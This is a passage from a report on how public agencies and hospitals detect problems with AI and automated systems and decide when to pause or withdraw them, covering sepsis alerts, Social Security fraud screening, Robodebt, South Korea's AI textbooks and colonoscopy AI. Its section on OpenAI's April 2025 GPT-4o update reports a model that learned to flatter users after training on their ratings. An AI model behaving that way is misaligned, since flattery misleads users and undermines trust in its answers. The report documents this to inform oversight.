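The number of alerts hardly changed at first, because the number of patients in hospital was falling while the share with an alert rose. A chart of that share would have shown the change sooner. The share had stayed between 9% and 10% in the eight weeks before the pandemic, so a rise to 15% would have stood out.

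Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the patients who remained were sicker. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, instead attribute the extra alerts to the pandemic changing what a fever implied about bacterial sepsis. Michigan did not need to settle the question before pausing the alerts, because nurses could not keep up with them and even accurate alerts are of little use if nobody has time to respond.

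Pausing sepsis alerts could harm patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. But that figure covers many different alert systems, and the Epic model had found few patients at Michigan whom doctors were not already treating, so this pause probably did little harm. Michigan also resumed alerts from the original model before moving to the new version in late 2024.

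### Drift in the cases or the data

Software can compare current cases with those in the training data and raise an alarm on the day they start to differ. Finlayson and colleagues divide the causes into changes in technology, population and behaviour, and give everyday examples. One model for detecting hip fractures relied partly on which scanner and technician had produced the image, so new equipment could make it less accurate. A hospital that takes over rural clinics acquires a different mix of patients. A celebrity's diagnosis can prompt people with few or no symptoms to come in.

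Comparing inputs over time misses changes in what the data mean. US hospitals recorded more sepsis after payment rules made the diagnosis more lucrative. A model judged against billing codes could then appear to improve or decline even if patients and their care had not changed.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital committee be told about every new device, software update or coding rule before it takes effect, and that clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. The committee also needs to tell clinicians what it did about each report, since people who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting.

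### Slower service and an empty search

When a system screens claims, an agency can track how many of its flags prove correct and how long other claimants wait. Both figures can be available within weeks, as they were at the US Social Security Administration.

On April 14, 2025, the Social Security Administration began running an anti-fraud algorithm on claims made by telephone. Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team DOGE was then working in the agency, and other officials had been making false or misleading claims about telephone fraud. Anyone the algorithm flagged would have to prove their identity at an office. Before the launch, the agency said the algorithm might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025). Staff had to hold even claims with nothing suspicious about them for up to three business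 days while the check ran.

The Social Security Administration checked more than 110,000 claims in the first month or so. It flagged fewer than 1% and found two with a high probability of fraud, neither confirmed, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). An internal memo of May 9 from the Social Security Administration (2025) reported no claims with a high probability of fraud. It also estimated that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, during a year of record new claims.

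The memo recommended ending the hold, and the agency did so effective May 17, 33 days after the launch. This partial rollback ended the delay for honest claimants. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the agency kept the algorithm but was refining it to flag only the most suspicious claims. Under the memo's plan, a specialist unit would handle any claim flagged after staff had decided it.

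A low number of hits can mean that there is little fraud or that the algorithm cannot recognise it, and only checking a random sample of unflagged claims could show which. Leland Dudek, a senior adviser and former acting head of the agency, objected that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days, but his figure covered direct-deposit transactions by telephone and internet. Agency staff regard fraud in those transactions as a separate problem from fraudulent claims.

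Social Security applied the check to every telephone claim at once, then exempted disability claims after staff objected. If it had started with a tenth of its offices, about 11,000 claims would have gone through the check in the same period. That would have been plenty to reveal the delay, and the other offices would have kept to their usual timetable.

### Complaints and successful appeals

Complaints can arrive within hours and may describe faults nobody thought to measure. Michigan's nurses complained before anyone had counted the alerts, and Social Security's staff objected before the agency had figures on fraud. An agency can track complaints per 1,000 decisions, but the rate also depends on how easy it is to complain and whether people expect an answer.

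When people drop a request after being flagged, it is hard to tell why. Social Security also checked telephone requests to change bank details, and up to 72% of the people it flagged did not try again. The agency took this as a strong sign that many of the requests were fraudulent, and estimated that its direct-deposit checks had saved $19.9 million. Nextgov/FCW points out that some of those people may have been genuine claimants who gave up. The agency could have checked by telephoning a random sample of them on numbers it already held.

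Successful appeals are stronger evidence than complaints because someone independent has examined the case. But they take much longer, and the people who appeal are rarely typical of those affected. An agency that waits for the success rate to cross a threshold may wait for years, so it should instead read the reasons given in the first few rulings. If a tribunal rejects the method of calculation, rather than correcting a typing error in one claimant's debt, every debt calculated that way is in doubt. Tribunals rejected the method used in Robodebt, but the scheme continued.

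### Serious incidents that nobody can trace

A death or serious injury can justify a pause on its own, but only if staff know that AI was involved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its hospital staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them use both with patient information. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined these tools.

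The department's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none, although staff were using the tools. One discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff had shared 135 instructions for others to reuse, and 79 of these were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising care.

Two gaps in the records explain the lack of reported AI incidents. The reporting form had no category for AI, so a safety manager would classify an incident by what happened to the patient. Medical records also didn't show whether AI had written a note, so investigators could not find the affected notes afterward. The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI category in 2025, but the form is shared with the Defense Department and there had been no decision.

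The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of which could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The notes also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. The inspectors did not report that the chat tools had injured anyone, but they had little chance of finding out from these records.

Part of the problem was how the department classified its AI tools. It treated Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact AI under the federal rules, so that tool needed testing and monitoring. It did not classify the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

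The department's leaders were reasonably concerned about bureaucracy, since the same federal memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. But adding a tick-box to the incident form and labelling AI-drafted notes would slow clinicians down very little, and without these steps the department cannot learn which uses are safe enough to leave alone.

The inspectors first warned the department in January 2026. MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* reports that the department then had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It has since brought its patient safety centre into AI oversight and plans to add an AI category to the form. The June review recommended that the department define which clinical uses are permissible, consider applying the safeguards for high-impact AI to the chat tools, and include AI in patient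 safety monitoring. The department accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. Staff can keep using the tools in the meantime.

### Unannounced changes by the supplier

An agency that rents a model can run the same set of cases through it every day and compare the answers. This reveals many changes within hours, but only in the qualities the cases test. OpenAI's tests were far more extensive than any agency could run, but they did not prevent the release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

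The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The small user trial before release relied partly on the same kind of ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the trial had the same bias as the training. None of the company's release tests measured flattery.

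Only the expert testers' doubts, which OpenAI overruled, had correctly signalled a problem. The company now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements are favourable. An agency could adopt a milder rule, under which an experienced caseworker's concerns delay the next stage of a rollout until someone has designed a test for the suspected fault.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A teacher who had checked ChatGPT's feedback on essays on Wednesday could have been using a noticeably different model by Friday without being told. Late on Sunday night, the company first changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback.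 OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Trouble can arise even when the model does not change. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record system can redefine a variable that a model depends on. When the inspectors examined the veterans department's two chat tools, neither could search the web. The department later reported that Copilot Chat now can, so an evaluation from the time of the review would not cover the tool that staff have today.

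### How many hospitals monitor their AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal US hospitals surveyed in 2024 used predictive AI built into their health records. Of these users, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After launch, 79% monitored or evaluated at least some of their models, but only 58% did so for all or most of them.

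Very few hospitals said they did no monitoring, but another 18% said they did not know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse with a concern is unlikely to know whom to tell.

The true picture is probably worse, because about half of the hospitals did not respond and a hospital could truthfully answer yes based on one annual review. The published results do not show how many hospitals had decided what finding would make them stop using a model. Estimates also vary with the counting method. For 2023, Chang and colleagues report that 80% of users evaluated accuracy, while another analysis of the same survey, covered by MedTech Dive, found that 61% evaluated their models.

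These figures cover only predictive models. In the same 2024 survey, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Generative AI's errors are harder to count because there is no single outcome to compare a drafted note with.

### Sorting the signals

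Whether a signal justifies an immediate pause depends on how soon it appears, how clearly it points to the system, and how much harm would occur while staff looked for the cause. Michigan, Social Security and OpenAI all acted before they fully understood what had gone wrong, and each had an earlier process to return to. Slow signals are still necessary for redress and for deciding whether to keep a system, but they arrive too late to protect the people whose cases produced them. An agency can get some of these signals sooner, for instance by checking its own accuracy every month instead of waiting for an outside study.

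| Response | Signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at once | More alerts than staff can answer | Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020 |
| Pause at once | Longer waits for everyone and almost no correct flags | Social Security's three-day hold |
| Pause at once | A supplier's update that visibly changes behaviour | GPT-4o, where the problem was clear two days after the rollout |
| Pause at once | A serious incident that staff can trace to the AI | Automatic pause in two of Utah's newer pilots |
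| Pause at once | A ruling that the method itself is unlawful | Robodebt, which continued despite such rulings |
| Investigate | Staff ignore most of the output | Ochsner, where no action followed seven alerts in eight |
| Investigate | A gap between groups or sites | The original Epic model at hospitals with more cancer patients |
| Investigate | Drift in the data with no visible effect on decisions | The hip-fracture model that depended on the scanner |
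| Investigate | Unease among experienced staff | OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o update |
| Investigate | No incident reports despite heavy use | The veterans' hospitals |
| Too slow to protect anyone | Outside studies of accuracy | The Epic model, three years after its release |
| Too slow to protect anyone | The overall success rate of appeals | Benefit refusals, where six months of decisions can precede the first result |

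## Systems withdrawn after full launch

South Korea and Australia each launched a national system despite warnings and later withdrew it. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model during the pilot, but by the time these two governments withdrew theirs, both had spent heavily and Australia had taken money from hundreds of thousands of people. South Korea ended the official status of its AI textbooks after one school term. Australia ran its automated debt scheme, Robodebt, for more than four years and will still be paying compensation in 2028.

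### South Korea's AI textbooks

In June 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to assess each pupil's level and pace, adapt the lessons and show teachers the results. According to *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026), the ministry planned to begin in 2025 with mathematics, English, information technology and Korean for special education, and to add most other subjects by 2028. In October 2023 it told publishers that every school would have to adopt the textbooks.

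The ministry prepared in a hurry. State auditors later found that it had settled the plan in seven internal meetings, without asking pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks or when. Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection* reports that the ministry invited publishers to submit products in August 2023 but issued key technical standards only in December, so publishers had to redesign their systems. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, told parliament that a printed textbook takes 33 months to develop, review and prepare for use, whereas the AI textbooks had taken 18.

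The auditors also found that the ministry had not run a pilot. The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms* had described trials of prototypes in selected schools as part of the evaluation plan. A technical trial of the textbooks' shared data platform was due to start on January 22, 2025, but the ministry was still receiving publishers' applications that day. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times* gives the new dates as February 4 to 21, which left less than two weeks between the end of the trial and the start of the school year.

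Opposition had been growing for months by then. In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition that opposed the textbooks and asked for research on how digital devices affect children. In October the heads of the regional education offices asked the ministry to slow down, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*. The ministry responded in November by dropping Korean language and home economics from the plan and delaying social studies and science until 2027.

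These changes affected later subjects but not the 2025 launch. According to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025), the ministry had set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers. But in a December survey of 2,626 teachers by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, 98.5% called the training insufficient, according to Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union was campaigning against the textbooks, so its respondents may have been more critical than most teachers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

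Parliament passed a bill to remove the textbooks' official status, but the acting president vetoed it. In January 2025 the ministry suspended the mandate for a year and let each school decide whether to use the textbooks. Two weeks before term, only 2,027 of 11,785 schools (17%) had completed the adoption process, according to Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts, 17% of Schools Nationwide*.

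More schools joined later, and 37% used the textbooks in the first term. Adoption largely followed politics. In Daegu, a stronghold of the conservative president who had championed the programme, 98% of schools adopted a textbook in at least one subject, but in more liberal Sejong only 8% did. A later comparison of pupils with and without the textbooks would therefore largely have compared conservative regions with liberal ones. If the ministry had chosen at random which willing schools got the textbooks, the voluntary year could have served as a trial.

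### One term in the classroom

The textbooks launched in March 2025. Rest of World reports that teachers and pupils complained of factual errors, technical faults and extra work. A pupil on Jeju Island said that technical problems had delayed all his classes and that the lessons did not suit his level. But a primary school teacher near Seoul found that the textbooks saved him time and helped him support struggling pupils, who liked the game-like exercises.

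Usage records suggest that his experience was uncommon. At the schools that had adopted the textbooks, an average of 60% of pupils never logged in between March and May. Only 8.1% used them on ten or more days, and ten days over that period is less than one a week. Of the 513 English and mathematics teachers the auditors surveyed at these schools, 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. The most common reason, which 53% of non-users gave, was that the textbooks were digital copies of the printed books with little added benefit.

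Publishers got more favourable results from a survey they ran with the Korea Textbook Association. More than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But teachers who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so a survey of active users leaves out most critics. If the 14.5% of teachers who had kept using the textbooks were equally positive, the satisfied users among them would make up about one in nine teachers at the adopting schools.

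Low use also does not prove that the textbooks taught badly. Teachers had little time to prepare, and some pupils may never have logged in because their teacher never asked them to. The auditors counted logins and asked teachers for their opinions. These data are useful for deciding whether to spend more money but are weak evidence of how much pupils learned.

Lee Jae Myung, who had promised to rescind the policy, won the presidency in June 2025. On August 4 parliament passed a new version of the vetoed law, limiting the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books. The law took effect on August 14. *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that schools may still use the AI products as supplementary material but have lost the funding for subscriptions. Some schools had already secured money for the autumn term. When the law passed, the ministry had no concrete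 plan for winding down the programme, but it promised schools guidance before term.

Adoption fell from 37% of schools to 19% in the term that began in September. Most classes returned easily to printed textbooks because they still had them and many had never stopped using them.

### Who paid for the reversal

The government spent 1.41 trillion won (about $910 million) on preparations between 2023 and 2025, according to the auditors. Publishers said they had invested 800 billion won (about $520 million). Running the programme would have cost much more. Subscription fees were projected to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, and the ministry had told regional education offices to pay them without consulting those offices. The withdrawal avoided large future fees, but most of the preparation money had already been spent.

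Publishers have cut back since. Chunjae Textbook began a restructuring in March 2026 that could eliminate hundreds of jobs, and Woongjin Thinkbig left the AI textbook business. Research spending has fallen even at companies whose sales and profits grew. Visang Education cut it by 37% in the first nine months of 2026 and i-Scream Media by 66%, according to 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*.

The publishers have also gone to court, so far without success. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and YBM against the decision to make adoption voluntary (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토*, 2026). In August it dismissed Chunjae's suit over the official notice on subscription fees (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026). Both dismissals were procedural and leave the publishers' main complaint undecided. More than ten publishers are seeking 200 billion won in damages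 in a separate case filed in June, and a constitutional complaint from November 2025 will probably take at least two years.

The publishers have a reasonable grievance, because the ministry told them that every school would be a customer and they hired staff on that basis. But they also knew that the product was untested and that parliament could change the law. If the ministry had announced in 2023 that it would extend the textbooks only after a successful pilot, the risk would have been explicit, and publishers could have built one subject first and hired more slowly. Some might have stayed out or asked for higher fees, but the ministry would then have learned what the project was likely to cost if it failed.

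### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt, which used no machine learning, compared the income on benefit recipients' tax records with the earnings they had reported to Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported earnings as a sign of a possible overpayment.

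Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits for the other half. The year's income of A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 each. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the calculation would show an overpayment of

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

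The true overpayment would be zero. Averaging gives the right answer only if a person's income was steady or the variation didn't affect the benefit. People who move in and out of work rarely have steady incomes.

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years, but used the results only to choose which files to check. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Anyone who failed to explain it owed the calculated amount. The department could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

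### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff warned at the same time that the resulting debts could be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law.

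By March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned this. It left out averaging, said no new law was needed and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. This account comes from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry, as quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four others. One of the two had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while preparing the Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

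Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, dates the scheme's pilot to early 2015. That May, the government announced a welfare budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. The pilot had barely begun, so it could not have justified that figure, and once the savings were in the budget, officials had a target to meet.

A pilot that measured success by the amount of debt identified would have made the scheme look productive, because averaging income produces debts whether or not people owe money. Checking a few hundred of the debts against payslips would have shown how many were wrong.

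The department moved the process online in September 2016 and was soon sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Recipients and welfare groups protested within months. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he and other members later ruled similarly. The department accepted the rulings for the individuals concerned but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so most recipients could not learn that others had won. The department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore.

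In 2018 an outside law firm also advised the Department of Social Services that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. Legal Aid lawyers then took individual cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, which removed the reason for a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not support a debt. On November 19 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and a week later it conceded a second Federal Court case.

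By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

### Why redress took longer than the scheme

Stopping Robodebt required little more than an instruction to staff. The scheme collected money but did not pay benefits, so nobody would go without income while it was off. Officers could still investigate overpayments using payslips and bank records, as they had before. Losing the expected revenue was a strong political reason for the government not to stop, but it was not a practical obstacle.

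Redress has taken much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The government stops using averaging alone, and recipients start a class action |
| November 2020 | It agrees to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves the settlement |
| 2022 | Recipients receive the A$112 million |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission publishes its report and thousands of documents |
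| September 2024 | Two recipients seek to reopen the settlement |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another A$475 million |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves the new settlement |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected period for fixed payments |
| Mid-2028 | Expected payments for individually assessed claims |

The November 2020 terms come from The Conversation, and the expected payment dates from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. If the last payments go out in July 2028, as the court estimates, redress will have taken eight years and eight months, about twice as long as the scheme ran.

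Sorting the debts caused part of the delay. Some were based entirely on averaging and others only partly. In other cases, officials had later recalculated the debt from better records and found that the person did owe something, sometimes as much as the government had collected. Before a refund, someone therefore had to establish how staff had calculated the debt and what the correct amount was. The settlement still groups people by these differences.

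Compensation for harm is slower still, because the agency's files do not record lost sleep, a missed rent payment or a psychiatric illness. Under the new settlement, people who repaid a wrongful debt can take A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm, and others can take A$1,000 if they show that the claim against them caused a loss. Anyone who wants more can instead submit evidence for individual assessment, with limits of A$20,000 for most non-financial loss and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a Robodebt contributed to a person's death, relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness. The fixed payments are a sensible way to help most people sooner, although some will receive less than they lost.

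Concealment caused the longest delay. Before the 2021 settlement, the recipients had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but their lawyers had not seen many of the relevant documents. The Royal Commission made these documents public two years later, which gave the recipients grounds for a new claim of misfeasance in public office, where officials know that their conduct is unlawful or recklessly ignore the possibility. The parties then had to negotiate again. If the government had disclosed the legal advice in 2019, one settlement might have been enough.

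Other government rules can also reduce compensation, because the state can normally tax it, count it as income or recover past benefits from it. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that Parliament therefore has to pass exemptions so that people on benefits do not lose part of their payment. An agency that pays redress should check these rules before it announces the amount.

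According to SBS, about 125,000 people have registered for the new A$475 million settlement. That is about A$3,800 each before deductions. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total to A$548.5 million. Including earlier refunds and payments, the government will have paid out about A$1.4 billion for a scheme that was supposed to provide most of a A$1.7 billion saving. Just over half of the payout is refunds of money the government should never have taken.

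### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority introduced a system in 2013 that scored childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. It treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. A civil servant had to review each high-risk claim but received no explanation of the score, and so had little basis for disagreeing with it.

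The authority suspended benefits during investigations and demanded large repayments, sometimes over minor errors. Families lost jobs and homes. These rules caused harm as well as the algorithm, and a fairer score would not have changed them. Amnesty also says the authority had a perverse incentive, because it had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money. As in Australia, a wrongful demand counted as a success unless someone overturned it.

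The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families in August 2017. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each in December 2020, and resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. Assessing the parents' claims has taken years.

### Los Angeles loses its supplier

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot meant to act as a personal assistant for pupils and give parents information about grades and attendance. A small company, AllHere, built it under a contract worth up to $6 million, of which the district had paid about half. In June AllHere put most of its staff on leave because it was running out of money, and the district took the chatbot offline. The company later filed for bankruptcy, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

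The district kept the website that had hosted the chatbot, and schools could carry on without Ed because they had used it for only three months. A former senior engineer at AllHere told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot had handled pupils' data in ways that broke the district's privacy rules. Taking a chatbot offline does not recover data it has already sent to other companies, so even this short deployment may have left privacy problems to fix.

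### Would a written halt criterion have helped?

| System | First clear signal | Government or district response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean textbooks | Parents' petition, May–June 2024 | Voluntary use in January 2025; end of textbook status in August | About 7 and 14 months |
| Robodebt | Internal legal advice, late 2014 | End of debts based on averaging alone, November 2019 | About 5 years |
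| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Government's resignation, January 2021 | More than 3 years |
| Ed | Supplier's staff put on leave, June 2024 | Chatbot taken offline the same month | Days |

In South Korea, the ministry could have set a halt criterion based on use, such as pausing new subscriptions if fewer than half of pupils logged in during the first month. This would probably have had the same result as the law, but sooner and with less dependence on who won the election. However, the government and publishers had already spent most of the money by March 2025, so a gate after a pilot in 2024 would have saved far more. It could also have given the ministry time to find out why some primary teachers liked the textbooks and most high schools did not use them.

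The most useful rule for Robodebt would have required the department to appeal within 28 days if a tribunal rejected the method behind a debt, or else stop using that method altogether. Because a single tribunal member can be wrong, the rule would let the department contest the ruling but not ignore it. Applied to Carney's first decision, it could have ended the scheme more than two years earlier.

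Robodebt's officials were already bound by the law, yet they left the legal problem out of the Cabinet proposal. They could have ignored a halt criterion too. A halt criterion would have been more likely to work if the tribunal had sent its rulings to someone outside the department with the power to suspend the scheme, and if those rulings had been public. A requirement to publish the legal advice before launch might have prevented the scheme altogether.

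The Dutch authority could have decided to halt the system if the share of accusations that failed an independent recheck passed a set limit. That would have required counting wrongful accusations, which nobody did. The authority judged its work by the money it recovered.

Testing Ed's answers could not have predicted the supplier's collapse. The district needed a condition covering the company itself, such as a duty to report cash shortages and to hand over data and software if it could no longer provide support. Such a condition might have given the district a warning and a more orderly shutdown, though it would not have saved the chatbot.

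### What a study of cancelled systems can and cannot show

These four cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how governments usually withdraw systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne, Data Justice Lab, 2022) identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It draws on news coverage, official documents and reports by civil society groups, and examines some cases more closely through interviews and freedom of information requests.

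Officials' doubts about whether the system worked were the most common reason for cancellation, contributing to about half of cases. The other leading reasons were protest or criticism from civil society, critical press coverage and legal action, and many systems ended for several reasons at once. The prominence of effectiveness is encouraging, because agencies can test for it themselves before a system is challenged in court. But an agency that cancels a system after a newspaper investigation may prefer to say that the system did not perform well enough.

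The study includes only systems known to have been stopped, so it misses faulty systems still in use and those that an agency dropped without telling anyone. It is therefore impossible to tell from the 61 cases which kind of pressure is most effective.

Suppose lawsuits challenge 100 faulty systems and end 30 of them, while serious internal evaluations examine 20 others and end 15. A list of cancelled systems would show twice as many ended by lawsuits as by evaluations, although evaluations worked 75% of the time and lawsuits only 30%. The list would also leave out the 75 faulty systems that survived and any that nobody challenged or evaluated.

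The same gap affects the delays in the table of four cases. Robodebt's delay of five years looks long, but a scheme with the same fault that is still running would be missing from the table because it has no end date. To estimate how often agencies stop bad systems, researchers would need a register that records every system from its launch, the results of any evaluation, and when and why the system ended, if it did.

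## What happens when the AI is taken away

South Korean classes returned to printed textbooks easily because many had never stopped using them. If staff have come to rely on an AI system, removing it could leave the service worse than before they had it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

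### Polish doctors working without AI

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. They were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off by date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the tool arrived with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

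| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The Hospitalist quotes them as saying the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior".

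Critics have proposed other causes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said doctors may have been tired or rushed because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. These figures may exaggerate the extra work because they cover only diagnostic examinations. When Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from the waiting list.

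Patient mix is therefore the more serious objection. The patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that differences in age and sex do not explain. The reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, which limited what the researchers could adjust for.

The results with the AI on add to this doubt. Doctors using it still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. Either their own detection had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Detection rates in aided and unaided examinations during the same months differed by only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Observing a few centres without AI over the same period would have shown whether detection fell there too.

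The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but they were so rare in the sample that a sizeable fall can't be ruled out.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. This difference matters for a rollback because a doctor might correct a habit within days but need retraining to recover a lost skill. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may give more attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

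If exposure to AI does weaken unaided work, trials in which the same staff work with and without the AI would make it look better than it is, because the comparison group would perform worse than the service did before the AI was introduced.

### Contrary findings from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial comes closer to a real rollback because the doctors stopped using the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

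| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

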